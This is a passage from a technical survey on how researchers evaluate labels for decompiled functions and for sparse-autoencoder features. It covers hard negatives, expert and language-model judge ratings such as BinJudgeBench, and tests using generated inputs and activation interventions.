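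Similarity scores can stay almost level while accuracy falls. Zhou and colleagues also measured how closely each function's name, return type and parameters resembled the originals. LLM4Decompile scored 0.78 on this for optimized code and 0.77 for obfuscated code, but its top-1 accuracy fell from 62% to 43%. The similarity score covers only the first line of each function, and the rest had become much harder to recognise. The researchers' own example is weaker evidence. At the lowest optimization level, LLM4Decompile had a higher average similarity than ReSource (0.69 against 0.66) but a lower top-1 accuracy (69% against 70%), and a one-point gap could easily be chance.

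Applying the procedure to names is a proposal, which Zhou and colleagues did not try. It would have three steps:

1. The explainer names a function in a stripped binary.
2. Researchers collect the decompiled code of that function and of others in the same program, and mask all the function names.
3. A scorer reads the new name and ranks the pieces of code by how well it fits them.

`lookup_digest` could do well here despite sharing no words with `get_hash_value`, while `get_value` would tie with every other function that gets a value.

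### Hard negatives

For features, the reader can instead use the label to pick out texts that activate the feature. Detection already works this way, but random silent texts rarely show that a label is too broad. Hard negatives are silent texts that a reader could mistake for active ones because they fit the label or activate a similar feature.

Consider the label "sport" for the feature that responds to tight ends. It fits every active text. If it also fits a share h of the silent texts in the test, its balanced accuracy is

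(1 + (1 − h))/2 = 1 − h/2.

With random silent texts, h is about 0.1 and the score is 0.95. If every silent text is about sport, h is 1 and the score is 0.5, the same as guessing. The narrow label "tight ends of the New England Patriots" scores 0.75 in both tests, so using hard negatives reverses the ranking of the two labels.

If researchers pick negatives because they fit the label, the score no longer depends on how common such texts are. A label might fit all 100 active texts and only ten silent ones in the whole collection. Its precision would be 0.91, but a test that used those ten as its negatives would score it 0.5. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing negatives without looking at the label, or by reporting how many texts they searched to find them.

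EleutherAI's researchers used the SAE, not the label, to find negatives. In the formula x̂ = Vf + c, each column of V is one feature's decoder direction, which is what the feature contributes to the rebuilt activations when it is active. Features whose decoder directions have high cosine similarity tend to respond to similar things. The researchers took texts that strongly activated a feature's ten nearest neighbours and used them as the silent texts in a detection test. Balanced accuracy fell from over 80% to roughly chance, and recovered as they moved to more distant neighbours.

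The labels only partly explain the low scores. Similar features are often active on the same texts, and the negatives still included such texts. If a share c of the negatives actually activates the feature, even a perfect label scores only 1 − c/2.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, avoided this problem by using as negatives only texts on which the target feature was inactive. They took SAEs from eight language models and sampled 100 random features from each. One model labelled the features, and another used the labels to predict which texts activated them. The average AUC was 0.79 with random negatives and 0.68 with negatives from neighbouring features. When the two models swapped roles, the AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.68.

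Hard negatives also changed the comparison between SAEs. In the first of these experiments, labels for Gemma 2 9B scored 0.83 on random negatives and those for GPT-2 scored 0.75, but both scored about 0.68 on hard negatives.

These labels did better than EleutherAI's near-chance result would suggest. Removing the false negatives probably helped, and the small size of the SAEs may have too. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for GPT-2 had about 3,000 features, and a feature's nearest neighbour is likely to be less similar to it in an SAE that small than in one with 100,000.

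Other researchers find hard negatives in different ways. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, choose silent sentences by similarity. They find that labels are easier to prove wrong with these sentences, and that existing labels tend to be too broad. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) describes a mixed test with 20 active texts, ten with zero activation, and ten near-misses. A broad label that fits all the near-misses and none of the other silent texts would still score 0.75, so it would help to report results for the two kinds of silent text separately. As a control, the paper scores each feature with another feature's label, much as Paulo and colleagues did. Any score above 0.5 in that control does not come from a correct description.

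### Contrast while writing the label

Similar items can also help an explainer write a better label. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026) describes an image-model neuron that responds to cartons. Cats often sit in cartons, so an explainer that sees only the activating pictures may label the neuron "cat".

The researchers therefore pair each activating picture x⁺ with a contrasting picture x⁻. This is the most similar picture on which the neuron's activation a(x) is below its average μ:

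x⁻ = arg max φ(x⁺)·φ(x), over all x with a(x) < μ,

where φ turns a picture into a vector of length 1. A model that can read images then looks at both sets and describes what is present only in the activating one. To choose among candidate labels, the researchers also subtract what the two pictures share:

v = φ(x⁺) − γ(φ(x⁺)·φ(x⁻))φ(x⁻).

They combine these vectors across the pairs and pick the label whose vector best fits the result. In the example, the subtraction removes much of "cat" and leaves "carton". The number γ, between 0 and 1, controls how much to subtract. If γ is too high, the method also removes part of the real concept.

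Bouanani and colleagues report that contrast makes labels more specific and more faithful to the neuron. But one of their tests can miss labels that are too narrow. They generate pictures from the label and check whether these activate the neuron more strongly than random pictures do. The label "cat" would score well for a neuron that responds to all pets, as long as few of the random pictures show pets. Testing the neuron on pictures of dogs as well would reveal the error.

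*SAEExplainer* contrasts labels instead of examples. It trains an explainer on pairs of labels for the same feature. A language model writes texts to fit each label, and the explainer learns to prefer the label whose texts activate the feature more strongly, even though the other sounds plausible.

### The choice of candidates

A discrimination score means little without a description of the candidates. If every wrong candidate has a probability p of fitting the label as well as the right one does, the expected top-1 accuracy among N candidates is

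[1 − (1 − p)^N] / (Np).

For a label that fits 1% of all functions, this gives an accuracy of 0.96 with ten random candidates, 0.63 with 100, and 0.01 with 10,853. Accuracy also falls when the candidates are more similar. If half of the wrong candidates fit the label, accuracy is 0.20 with ten candidates. Two explainers' scores are comparable only if the reader chose from the same candidates for both.

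Duplicates can make the task unfair. If a program contains two copies of a function, a perfect name for one also fits the other, so its top-1 accuracy can't exceed 0.5. Masking can create more duplicates, because functions that differ only in their names become identical.

SAEs produce a subtler version of this problem when they split a concept among several features. *From Atoms to Trees* (2026) describes a broad feature for science, technology and research, with a narrower feature for scientific disciplines below it. The narrower feature divides into one for words like "science" and "scientists" and another for names of disciplines, such as "biology" and "physics". A reader given the label "science" could reasonably pick any of the four.

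A hard negative may expose a gap in the feature rather than a mistake in the label. Feature absorption can cause this, because a text about biology counts against the label "science" if a narrower feature is active on it instead. Some features also fail to activate reliably on texts similar to their activating examples. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) study this problem in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* and argue that a clean set of activating examples doesn't reveal it.

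One remedy is to group features that are active on nearly the same texts and accept any member of the group as a correct answer. The groups have to be based on activations, because grouping by label would put the 101 "plural nouns" features in a single group and give that uninformative label a perfect score.

### Labels that win for the wrong reason

A label can be easy to match to its feature and still describe it poorly. A reader given the label "tight ends of the New England Patriots" would easily choose the tight end feature over features for quarterbacks and coaches, even though the label misses half of the texts that activate the feature. Measuring the label's recall on fresh texts that activate the feature would reveal these misses.

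A label that mentions an odd detail can identify a function even better. If only one function in a program contains the number 7919, the label "uses 7919" supplies all 13.4 bits needed to identify it, but an analyst learns nothing about what the function does. Distinctiveness can therefore be only one criterion when experts rate a name.

Such details are easier to guard against for features than for functions. If the explainer's examples happened to mention one player and the label is that player's name, the label will fail on new texts about other tight ends. A function has only one body, so the explainer and the reader see the same code, including its odd details. Researchers could mask numbers and strings in the reader's copy, but that would also hide error messages, which are sometimes the best clue to a function's purpose.

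## Rating labels with expert readers and language-model judges

The label "uses 7919" can identify a function without helping anyone understand it. Helpfulness is a matter of judgment, so researchers ask experts to rate labels against written criteria. Experts are slow and expensive, so researchers usually have them rate a few hundred labels, then find a language-model judge whose ratings follow theirs and use it to rate the rest.

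Shang and colleagues tested this plan for function names with a benchmark called BinJudgeBench. Researchers who label features have tried similar ratings on a smaller scale and checked them less against people's judgments.

### Three experts and 411 names

Shang and colleagues had eight models, including GPT-4o and two systems built for binaries, name every function in their collection. They drew 385 of the resulting 2.8 million names at random and added 26 so that every combination of model, processor architecture and optimization level appeared at least once. Three of the researchers, each with over three years' experience in reverse engineering, rated all 411 names. They discussed the first ten, then rated the rest separately, without knowing which model had produced each name.

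The experts gave each name a single score based on whether it reflects what the code does, saves an analyst effort, is natural, and distinguishes the function from similar ones.

| Score | Description of the name |
|---|---|
| 5 | Specific and natural, clearly distinguishes similar functions |
| 4 | Correct but slightly generic |
| 3 | Basically correct but too broad |
| 2 | Weakly related |
| 1 | Unrelated or meaningless |

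Krippendorff's alpha measures how well several raters agree:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance).

Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. The version for ordered scales penalizes a three-point difference more than a one-point difference. Alpha was 0.80 for names, compared with 0.71 for summaries of functions and 0.66 for rewritten code, which the experts also rated. By convention, 0.80 is about the level that allows firm conclusions. However, three co-authors who practise together will probably agree more than strangers would.

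For 73 names, the highest and lowest scores differed by at least two points, and the experts met to settle on a final score. For the others, they used the score that at least two of them had given.

### What the scale rewards

A correct but broad name scores above a wrong one. This makes sense for an analyst, because `process_data` wastes time but `delete_user` on a function that prints a banner could mislead the whole investigation. It also gives a cautious explainer a safe option. Suppose a specific guess gets 5 if it is right and 1 if it is wrong. If the chance of being right is p, the expected score is

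5p + (1 − p) = 1 + 4p,

which is higher than the safe 3 only if p is more than one half. The names in the benchmark averaged 2.42, so an explainer that gave every function a correct but overly broad name would beat the average. Unlike recall, however, the scale doesn't give such a name the top score.

A single score also doesn't show why the expert gave it. An expert might give a name 3 because it is too broad or because part of it is misleading, so the benchmark can't show whether a judge notices breadth in particular. Distinctiveness is especially hard to rate because the experts assessed one function at a time. They could tell that `get_value` sounds generic, but not how many other functions in the program it would fit.

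### Judges and text scores

Shang and colleagues compared the experts' ratings with 12 text scores, which need the original name, and nine judges, which received only the decompiled code, the proposed name and the rating criteria. Their main measure of agreement is Kendall's tau. It takes every pair of names and checks whether the experts and the score put them in the same order. If C pairs are in the same order, D are in the opposite order, and there are no ties,

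τ = (C − D) / (C + D).

A tau of 0.50 then means the same order for 75% of pairs, and 0.69 means the same order for about 85%.

| Method | Kendall | Spearman | Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| METEOR | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Token F1 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| ChrF++ (character n-grams) | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| SentenceBERT (embedding cosine) | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| BLEU | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
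| **Average of 12 text scores** | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Phi-4 | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| **Average of 9 judges** | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.68 |

Every language-model judge except Phi-4 agrees with the experts more closely than any text score does. Phi-4, a small model, does about as well as counting shared words. With 411 names, the 95% confidence interval for the best tau is roughly 0.65 to 0.72, so the order of the top three judges is uncertain. None of the nine judges is among today's leading models, and newer models may do better.

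Kendall's tau overstates the judges' lead over text scores. Experts who use only five scores give many pairs of names the same rating, and the usual correction for ties penalizes a method that rarely produces them. If the ratings were spread evenly over the five levels, a cosine score that matched their order perfectly would get a tau of only √0.8, or 0.89, while a judge using the same five levels could reach 1. By Pearson correlation, SentenceBERT (0.66) is close to the average judge (0.68) but well behind the best. Shang and colleagues prefer rank correlations because the gap between a 1 and a 2 may not equal the gap between a 4 and a 5.

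A judge can also be too generous despite a high correlation. If it added a point to every name's score, its ranking would stay the same, but a team that accepted all names with a score of 4 would accept many bad ones.

### Where judges go wrong

Shang and colleagues found that the experts' score and the judges' average score differed by at least two points on 149 of the 1,233 items in their three tasks. Seventy of these were names, or 17% of all the names, while only 18 were summaries. A name of two or three words gives a judge much less to check than a summary does.

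The researchers examined 100 of these cases by hand, drawn from all three tasks. In 34, the decompiled code lacked clues such as text strings or calls to known library functions, so the judges had to guess. In 14, the answer depended on code outside the function, such as the functions that call it. In 12, the judges rewarded output that read well but that the code didn't support. The remaining 40 fit none of these patterns.

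A function that mixes the bytes of its input into one number illustrates the first two problems. Without strings or callers, `update_checksum` and `get_hash_value` both look plausible. A more capable judge could not tell which name is right from the same code, but it might do better if it could see the functions that use the result.

Shang and colleagues separately measured the judges' preference for fluent output. They picked 100 convincing-sounding items from those the experts had scored 1 or 2. The judges scored these above 3 in 59.0% of cases, compared with 46.7% for all items with those expert scores. The difference came mostly from names, and the researchers consider the bias small enough to accept. The judges' general leniency is more worrying than the added effect of fluency, because nearly half of their scores for all the bad output were above the middle of the scale.

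Disagreement among experts doesn't help identify the cases where judges fail. Of the 411 names, the experts disagreed with each other on 73, and the judges disagreed with the experts on 70. Twelve names are in both groups, about as many as we would expect if the two were unrelated (70 × 73/411 ≈ 12). The experts disagreed mainly about mediocre output, where taste matters, and usually agreed about clearly good or bad output.

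### The choice of model and prompt

The correlations for judges in the table above are slightly optimistic because they come from the settings that worked best for each model across the three tasks, on the same items that Shang and colleagues used to measure agreement. Over all 81 combinations of model, prompt and temperature (which controls how random a model's answers are), the average tau for names was 0.57, and the lowest was 0.29.

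The researchers tried three prompts. One contained only the instructions and criteria, another added an example for each of the five scores, and a third had the judge reason step by step before giving a score. The next table shows tau for names at the lowest temperature.

| Judge | Instructions only | With examples | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
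| GPT-4o | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Codestral | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| **Average of 9 judges** | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.56 |

Shang and colleagues conclude that examples generally help the largest models. That holds less well for names than for the other two tasks, and on average the plain instructions did best. Reasoning helped Codestral but made most judges worse, perhaps because it led them to infer a purpose that the code didn't support. Price was a poor guide to quality. With plain instructions, judging the 411 names cost $2.33 with Claude and $0.11 with Gemini, and their tau values were 0.70 and 0.67.

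Since no setting was best for everything, the researchers built BinJudge, which picks one of the 81 for each item. A frozen encoder turns the decompiled code into a vector, and a small network uses the vector and the type of task to predict which setting will come closest to the experts' score at a low cost. On names outside its training data, BinJudge reached a tau of 0.74, compared with 0.70 for Claude with plain instructions, at 7% of Claude's cost. The saving is more impressive than the gain in agreement. Because BinJudge doesn't use the proposed name to choose a setting, it can't send suspiciously fluent names to a stricter judge.

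The researchers also calculated that choosing the best setting for each name would give a tau of 0.93. This isn't a realistic target, because with 81 judges using a five-point scale, one of them will often match the experts by luck, and identifying that judge requires already knowing the experts' score.

### Do judges prefer their own names?

GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Coder both wrote names for the benchmark and judged them. To test for favouritism, Shang and colleagues calculated how well each model's ratings correlated with the experts' ratings, once for names the model had written and once for names written by others. The two correlations did not differ significantly, so Shang and colleagues conclude that the judges show no preference for their own style.

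The test can't support that conclusion, because a judge that gave each of its own names an extra point would have the same correlation. A better test would subtract the experts' score from the judge's score, then compare the average difference for the judge's own names with the average difference for other models' names. Each model also wrote only about 50 of the 411 names, so even a fairly large difference between the two correlations could go unnoticed.

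### Raters who could see the answer

Shang and colleagues validated a judge that works without a reference by comparing it with experts who had one. The experts had the source code, the project name and the compiler settings.

The experts knew what the code was for, so their ratings are a better standard than guesses from decompiled code. A judge that agrees with them despite having less information is useful in practice. But some of the judge's apparent errors are unavoidable, because compilation removed information that the source contains. The experts may also have favoured names close to the original, even when another name would have served an analyst just as well.

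A second group of experts could rate the same names from the decompiled code alone. If these experts made the same mistakes as the judges, the problem would be missing information. Otherwise, the judges would have room to improve.

People who build a benchmark together may also share views about what makes a good name. Shang and colleagues asked an outside expert from industry to rate 50 items per task, added these ratings to their own, and found similar results. But adding one rater to three can't change the combined scores much. Comparing the expert's ratings directly with theirs would be a stronger check.

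### Rubrics for features

A judge rates a feature's label by reading texts that activate the feature, since there is no code to read. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) used an early rubric for such ratings on SAE features of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Claude 3 Opus rated about 1,000 activations for each of four features, on a scale from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match between the label and the highlighted text). For a feature that activates on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, almost all strong activations matched the label, while weaker ones included other bridges and monuments.

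Templeton and colleagues use this test to measure the specificity of the feature rather than the label. Every text in the test activates the feature, so the ratings measure something close to the label's recall. The label "landmarks" would fit the weak activations better than "Golden Gate Bridge", and could get higher ratings there despite being far too broad. The researchers chose the four features for being easy to interpret, and checked the ratings only informally.

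*Llama Scope* (2024) contains a rubric for judging a feature's activations without seeing its label. The judge gives 5 if the activations follow a clear pattern with no exceptions, 2 if they share a broad theme, and 1 if they have no visible pattern. This distinguishes a bad label from a feature that no short label could describe.

Results from *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) show why that distinction is needed. The researchers trained a language model to write a label directly from a feature's decoder direction, and wanted good existing labels as training data. They inspected 200 random features from one SAE on Neuronpedia. For 155 of them, the examples that activated the feature most strongly had no coherent pattern. Only 23 of the other 45 had an accurate label, so 11.5% of the features were usable for training.

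They therefore built a filter, in which a judge sees a label with up to 12 strongly activating examples and answers three questions:

- Does the label fit each example, judged at the marked token rather than by the general topic?
- How consistent are the examples with each other, ignoring the label, on a scale from 1 to 5?
- How specific is the label, from 1 for an unrelated list to 5 for a precise account?

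Labels that pass a lenient first round go through a stricter one that uses at most eight examples. To qualify as training data, a label must score at least 4 for both consistency and specificity, and fit at least seven of eight examples. A "vague umbrella label" gets only 2 for specificity, so it fails. The first-round instructions also list phrases, such as "words with subsequent context" and "sentence endings", that can't score above 2 unless the label includes something more concrete.

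This is the most direct defence against vague labels in any of these rubrics, but it has two weaknesses. If a feature really is active at the ends of sentences, the filter would reject the correct label. The judge is also given no texts on which the feature is inactive, so it can't check whether the label fits those too. Meng and colleagues checked 50 labels that passed and found them generally good. Checking a sample of rejected labels would show how many good ones the filter loses.

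To evaluate their finished system, they use a much looser judge. It counts a new label as agreeing with the one from Neuronpedia if the two mean the same, overlap strongly or are directly associated, or if one is a subset of the other. "Sport" would therefore count as agreeing with "tight ends". The system's best agreement rates, between 52% and 81% on different sets of features, include any labels that are too broad in this way.

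Xu and colleagues also have GPT-4 compare each name predicted by GenNm, their variable-naming system, with the original. It gives two scores from 1 to 5, one for whether the name belongs to the right domain, such as networking, and one for its meaning. On a sample of 1,632 variables, more than half of GenNm's names got at least 4 on both. But a vague name can get 4 for meaning if its overall purpose is right. For example, `buffer` could get 4 for meaning when the original is `packet`, although it would probably get only 3 for domain because it doesn't mention networks. The instructions for scoring meaning also contain a mistake, because the heading makes 1 the best score while the descriptions below it make 5 the best.

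| Rating method | Likely result for a correct but broad label |
|---|---|
| Shang and colleagues, function names | 3 out of 5 |
| Xu and colleagues, meaning of variable names | Up to 4 out of 5 |
| Templeton and colleagues, feature labels | Can get the top score |
| Meng and colleagues, filter | 2 or 3 out of 5, rejected |
| Meng and colleagues, evaluation | Counts as correct |

An average rating of 4 is therefore hard to interpret without the rubric. An explainer trained to get high ratings from one of these judges could also learn patterns that another would rate lower.

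### Agreement with people about features

Xu and colleagues justify their GPT-4 judge by citing earlier work in which GPT-4 agreed with human opinion of code summaries better than automatic scores did. That is only indirect evidence that GPT-4 can judge function names. A few studies have directly compared language-model judges with people on feature labels.

The closest counterpart to BinJudgeBench is in *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026). Their system describes what activates a feature, what the feature does to the model's output, and how the two are related. For example, a feature might be active on words about cats and make the model more likely to write "cute". A judge rates the description of the relation from 1 to 5. Two researchers rated 40 of these descriptions without seeing the judge's scores or each other's. Their agreement was 0.84 by weighted kappa, which,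 like alpha, corrects for chance. The judge's scores had Spearman correlations of 0.81 and 0.78 with the two researchers' ratings.

These figures look as good as those for function names, but they are less certain. With only 40 items, the 95% confidence interval for 0.81 is roughly 0.67 to 0.90. Liu and colleagues also deliberately chose items with low, middling and high scores, which makes a high correlation easier to achieve. When a second model judged the results for 250 features, its scores correlated with the first model's at only 0.65. Most of those results were good by then, so the scores had less room to vary.

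Raters in two studies answered simpler questions. In *RouterInterp* (2026), two people and a judge gave yes-or-no answers about labels for parts of a model. The judge agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other, though the study was too small to rule out a moderate difference. In *C²R* (2026), three people predicted activations from labels, and 97.3% of their answers matched the judge's. The correlation between the resulting scores, 0.74, is more informative, because a match rate can be high simply because most answers are no.

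*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) uses a stricter procedure, the alternative annotator test. The test leaves out one person at a time and checks whether the language-model judge agrees with the remaining people at least as well as that person does, after a small allowance in the judge's favour because it is cheaper. Three graduate students and the judge read descriptions of 100 features and picked which of three sets of texts matched each description. The judge passed the test against all three students.

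*Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) gives the clearest warning that a language-model judge can be too lenient. Three psychologists and a language model independently decided which of 723 candidate features were valid. The psychologists settled on 138 and the model accepted 286, with 103 in common. The model found 75% of the features the psychologists accepted, but the psychologists rejected 64% of those the model accepted. The two gave the same answer for 70% of the candidates, but much of this agreement would occur by chance, and correcting for it gives a kappa of only about 0.31. Shang and colleagues' judges were also too lenient with bad names.

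### What a benchmark for features would need

Feldhus and Kopf note that human evaluation is less common in this field than in related ones. They suggest this is because it is hard to say what a polysemantic component does, and because researchers have mostly written explanations for experts who are debugging models. To address the first problem, a benchmark like BinJudgeBench should include features without a clear pattern and let raters answer that a feature has no good short label. Otherwise, a judge could do well on the benchmark and still approve confident labels for features that no short label fits.

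The candidate labels should come from several explainers, as Shang and colleagues' names did, and include some deliberate errors. For the tight end feature, raters and judges could compare "tight ends", "sport", "tight ends of the New England Patriots" and a fluent but wrong label. The results would show whether a judge prefers the correct label to the broad one. Several hundred labels would be enough for a useful estimate. With 411 names, the confidence interval for the best judge's Spearman correlation runs from about 0.75 to 0.82, much narrower than Liu and colleagues' interval.

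Raters should give separate scores for whether a label covers the texts that activate the feature, whether it excludes those that don't, and whether its meaning is clear. To score these, they would need to see texts with strong and weak activations, random texts that don't activate the feature, and hard negatives from similar features. Most raters should be people who did not design the benchmark, and it should report how well they agreed on each question before any discussion. For language-model judges, it should report both the correlation with human scores and the average difference from them, to show whether the judges are lenient or favor their own labels.

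Shang and colleagues' experts learned what each function was for from its source code. This is the hardest part to reproduce because a feature has nothing equivalent, but raters could test the feature itself. To decide whether "football positions" is too broad a label for the tight end feature, they could write a sentence about a quarterback, run it through the network, and see whether the feature is active.

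## Testing labels with generated inputs and interventions

To check whether the tight end feature is active on quarterbacks, a researcher can write a sentence about a quarterback. A language model can write hundreds of such sentences from the label alone, and an image generator can do the same with pictures. Researchers can also change the feature while the model is running and check whether the output changes as the label predicts. Tests with generated inputs penalize labels that are too broad more than labels that are too narrow, while most interventions do roughly the reverse.

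### Pictures made from a label

Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, test labels for neurons in image models in three steps:

1. An image generator draws a set of pictures from the label.
2. The researchers run the network on these pictures and on a control set of ordinary photographs, and record the neuron's activation on each.
3. They calculate how far the two sets of activations differ.

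They use two scores. One is the AUC, which here measures how reliably generated pictures activate the neuron more than controls do. The other is the mean activation difference,

MAD = (mean on generated pictures − mean on controls) / (standard deviation on controls).

The test only works if the network responds similarly to generated pictures and photographs. For 50 categories, the matching output neurons responded slightly more strongly to generated pictures than to photographs. The correct labels for these neurons had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99 in each of four networks, compared with 0.44 to 0.49 for random labels.

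Kopf and colleagues then scored several explainers on hidden neurons, whose functions are unknown. Labels from INVERT, which picks a category from a list, had average AUCs between 0.73 and 0.96 across six networks. Labels from MILAN, which writes free text, had averages between 0.44 and 0.65. INVERT has an advantage because it chooses its labels by their AUC on real pictures. MILAN is at a disadvantage because an image generator can't easily draw labels like "white areas" or "similar patterns". Kopf and colleagues reply that a label should make sense to people. That is fair for "similar patterns" but less so for "white areas", which could be accurate. *LINE* (2026), a newer explainer, still uses CoSy as a benchmark. It also generates pictures while searching for labels, so it may have an advantage like INVERT's.

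CoSy is strict with broad labels. If a share p of the generated inputs activates the feature and the rest are no different from the controls, then

AUC = p + (1 − p)/2 = (1 + p)/2.

The same formula applies to generated texts. The label "tight ends" would score 1. If a language model wrote texts about sport in the same proportions as the collection in the earlier example, 1% of them would activate the tight end feature, and "sport" would score 0.505, barely better than guessing, although its balanced accuracy on random texts was 0.95. But the score depends on which examples the generator tends to produce. If a fifth of its texts about sport mentioned tight ends, "sport" would score 0.60.

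### FADE's four measures

FADE, by Puri and colleagues, combines a test on generated texts with two tests on natural texts and one intervention. A language model, usually GPT-4o mini, writes and rates the texts.

Clarity measures whether texts written from the label activate the feature more than random natural texts do. It is |2·AUC − 1|, which equals p under the assumptions above. The absolute value allows for neurons that represent a concept by becoming less active. If neither the generated texts nor the random texts activate an SAE feature, every comparison is a tie. The printed formula gives no credit for ties, so the AUC would be 0 and the label would get a perfect clarity score of 1. Counting each tie as half a win gives an AUC of 0.5 and a clarity of 0, as intended. Many SAE features have low clarity in the published results, so the software presumably handles ties correctly.

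Responsiveness uses the same formula on natural texts, which the researchers draw from the strongest activations and from lower activation levels. The language model rates each text 0, 1 or 2 for how clearly it fits the label, and the researchers drop the texts rated 1.

Purity uses the same ratings to check whether the strongest activations belong to texts that fit the label. Ranking the texts by activation and moving down the list, the researchers calculate

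Σ (rⱼ − rⱼ₋₁) pⱼ,

where pⱼ is the share of texts so far that fit the label and rⱼ is the share of all fitting texts found so far. This treats the label as the truth and the feature as the prediction, and the result depends on the mix of texts in the sample.

Faithfulness is the intervention. The model continues random texts several times, with the feature multiplied by a different factor each time. If R₀ is the share of continuations that fit the label when the feature is set to zero, and R is the highest share for any factor, then

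faithfulness = (R − R₀)/(1 − R₀),

or 0 if R is below R₀. Picking the highest of several noisy shares tends to inflate the score a little, even for a feature with no effect.

The pattern of low scores suggests what went wrong.

| Low scores | Example or typical case | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity only | "Belt", for a feature that responds to "under someone's belt" | The label is close but not specific enough |
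| Clarity and purity | A label about "each", for a feature also active on unrelated words | The label leaves out much of what activates the feature |
| Purity only | A label for the main concept of a polysemantic feature | The label covers one concept of several |
| Responsiveness and purity | A label worded too broadly | Many texts that fit don't activate the feature |
| Faithfulness only | A label that fits the inputs | The feature doesn't promote the concept in the output |

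The label "belt" shows what generated texts add. The natural texts the researchers selected probably mentioned few ordinary belts, so the label scored well on them. A language model asked to write about belts would mention leather and buckles, and the feature would not activate on that text.

Puri and colleagues scored 1,000 features from one layer of Gemma 2 2B and from each of two SAEs for that layer. These are the averages for their own labels:

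| | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| SAE with 16,000 features | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| SAE with 65,000 features | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.15 |

SAE features have higher purity than neurons, as we would expect if each feature responds to fewer things. Their clarity is lower than that of neurons, and it falls further in the larger SAE. The researchers suggest that larger SAEs divide concepts more finely, so explainers struggle to find precise enough words.

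The faithfulness scores are harder to compare. The researchers multiply a neuron's existing activation, which changes little if it is close to zero, but for SAE features they multiply the highest activation found in the data. Part of the gap between 0.01 and 0.17 may therefore come from the stronger intervention on SAE features. Faithfulness also misses features that suppress a concept, because a concept that is already rare can hardly become rarer. The researchers did not check whether the altered text still made sense.

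### Activity that generated inputs miss

The label "tight ends of the New England Patriots" would get a clarity of 1, because every text generated from it mentions a tight end and so activates the feature. The label misses half of the feature's activity, but none of the generated texts are about tight ends from other teams, so the omission doesn't lower the score.

Oikarinen and colleagues explain the problem using their list c, which records the inputs that fit a label. In a test like CoSy, c is 1 for generated pictures and 0 for all the controls, even though some controls may also fit the label. A score that penalized these missing 1s would penalize correct labels. Researchers therefore use scores that ignore them, but those scores, including both of CoSy's, fail the missing-labels test.

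One remedy is to have another model check which control inputs fit the label, and another is to measure precision on generated inputs and recall on natural ones. Huang and colleagues had already taken the second approach in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. For each of Bills and colleagues' labels, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit and put each into a sentence. The share that activated the neuron was the label's precision. For recall, the researchers found words in ordinary text that activated the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether they fit the label. This method produced the average F1 of 0.56 for labels with high simulation scores. Labels assigned to random neurons had an F1 of 0. One neuron labelled "days of the week" did not activate on "Thursday" in one sentence but did activate in another about Philadelphia.

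Small tests of this kind can also be too easy. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) have a language model write five sentences that should activate the feature and five unrelated ones. The label passes if the first five have the higher average activation. If an SAE feature doesn't activate on any of the unrelated sentences, the label passes as long as one of the first five activates it. Even if each of those five has only a 20% chance of activating the feature, the label passes 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵). The model is also instructed to write sentences that use the words of the label and take it literally, "without trying to generalize", so they are a poor test of whether a label covers a whole concept or only a few words.

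Generated inputs can also activate features that stored examples do not. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested 1,850 SAE features that seemed dead because no text in the available data had activated them. They wrote prompts based on the words each feature promotes in the output. The prompts activated 62% of the features in one type of SAE and 9% in another. In most cases, a single word or piece of a word was enough.

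### Swapping activations between prompts

A neuron can activate on years without influencing what the model writes about them. Huang and colleagues tested for influence by swapping activations between prompts in GPT-2 XL. They illustrate the method with a neuron labelled "years". They would record the neuron's activation while the model processes "The year after 2000 is", then run the model on "The year after 2023 is" with the recorded activation in place of the neuron's own. If the neuron carries the year, the model should output 2001 instead of 2024.

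The model had to convert units such as miles, compare numbers, put verbs in the right tense and name capital cities. The researchers swapped groups of neurons chosen in one of three ways: by label, at random, or by how well their activations matched the words in question. On most tasks, swapping neurons chosen by label changed the answer about as often as swapping random ones. Only neurons with labels about numbers did better. Neurons chosen by their activations did far better on every task, so activations were much more useful than labels for finding neurons to edit.

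This 2023 result partly reflects the neurons, not just the labels. The researchers found no task on which swapping a single neuron changed the answer, so even a perfect label for one neuron might have failed.

### Labels based on a feature's effects

Most explainers see only the texts that activate a feature, so it is not surprising that their labels are a poor guide to its effects. Gur-Arieh and colleagues propose two ways to write labels from the output side. One, called VocabProj, calculates

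w = W_U · LayerNorm(v),

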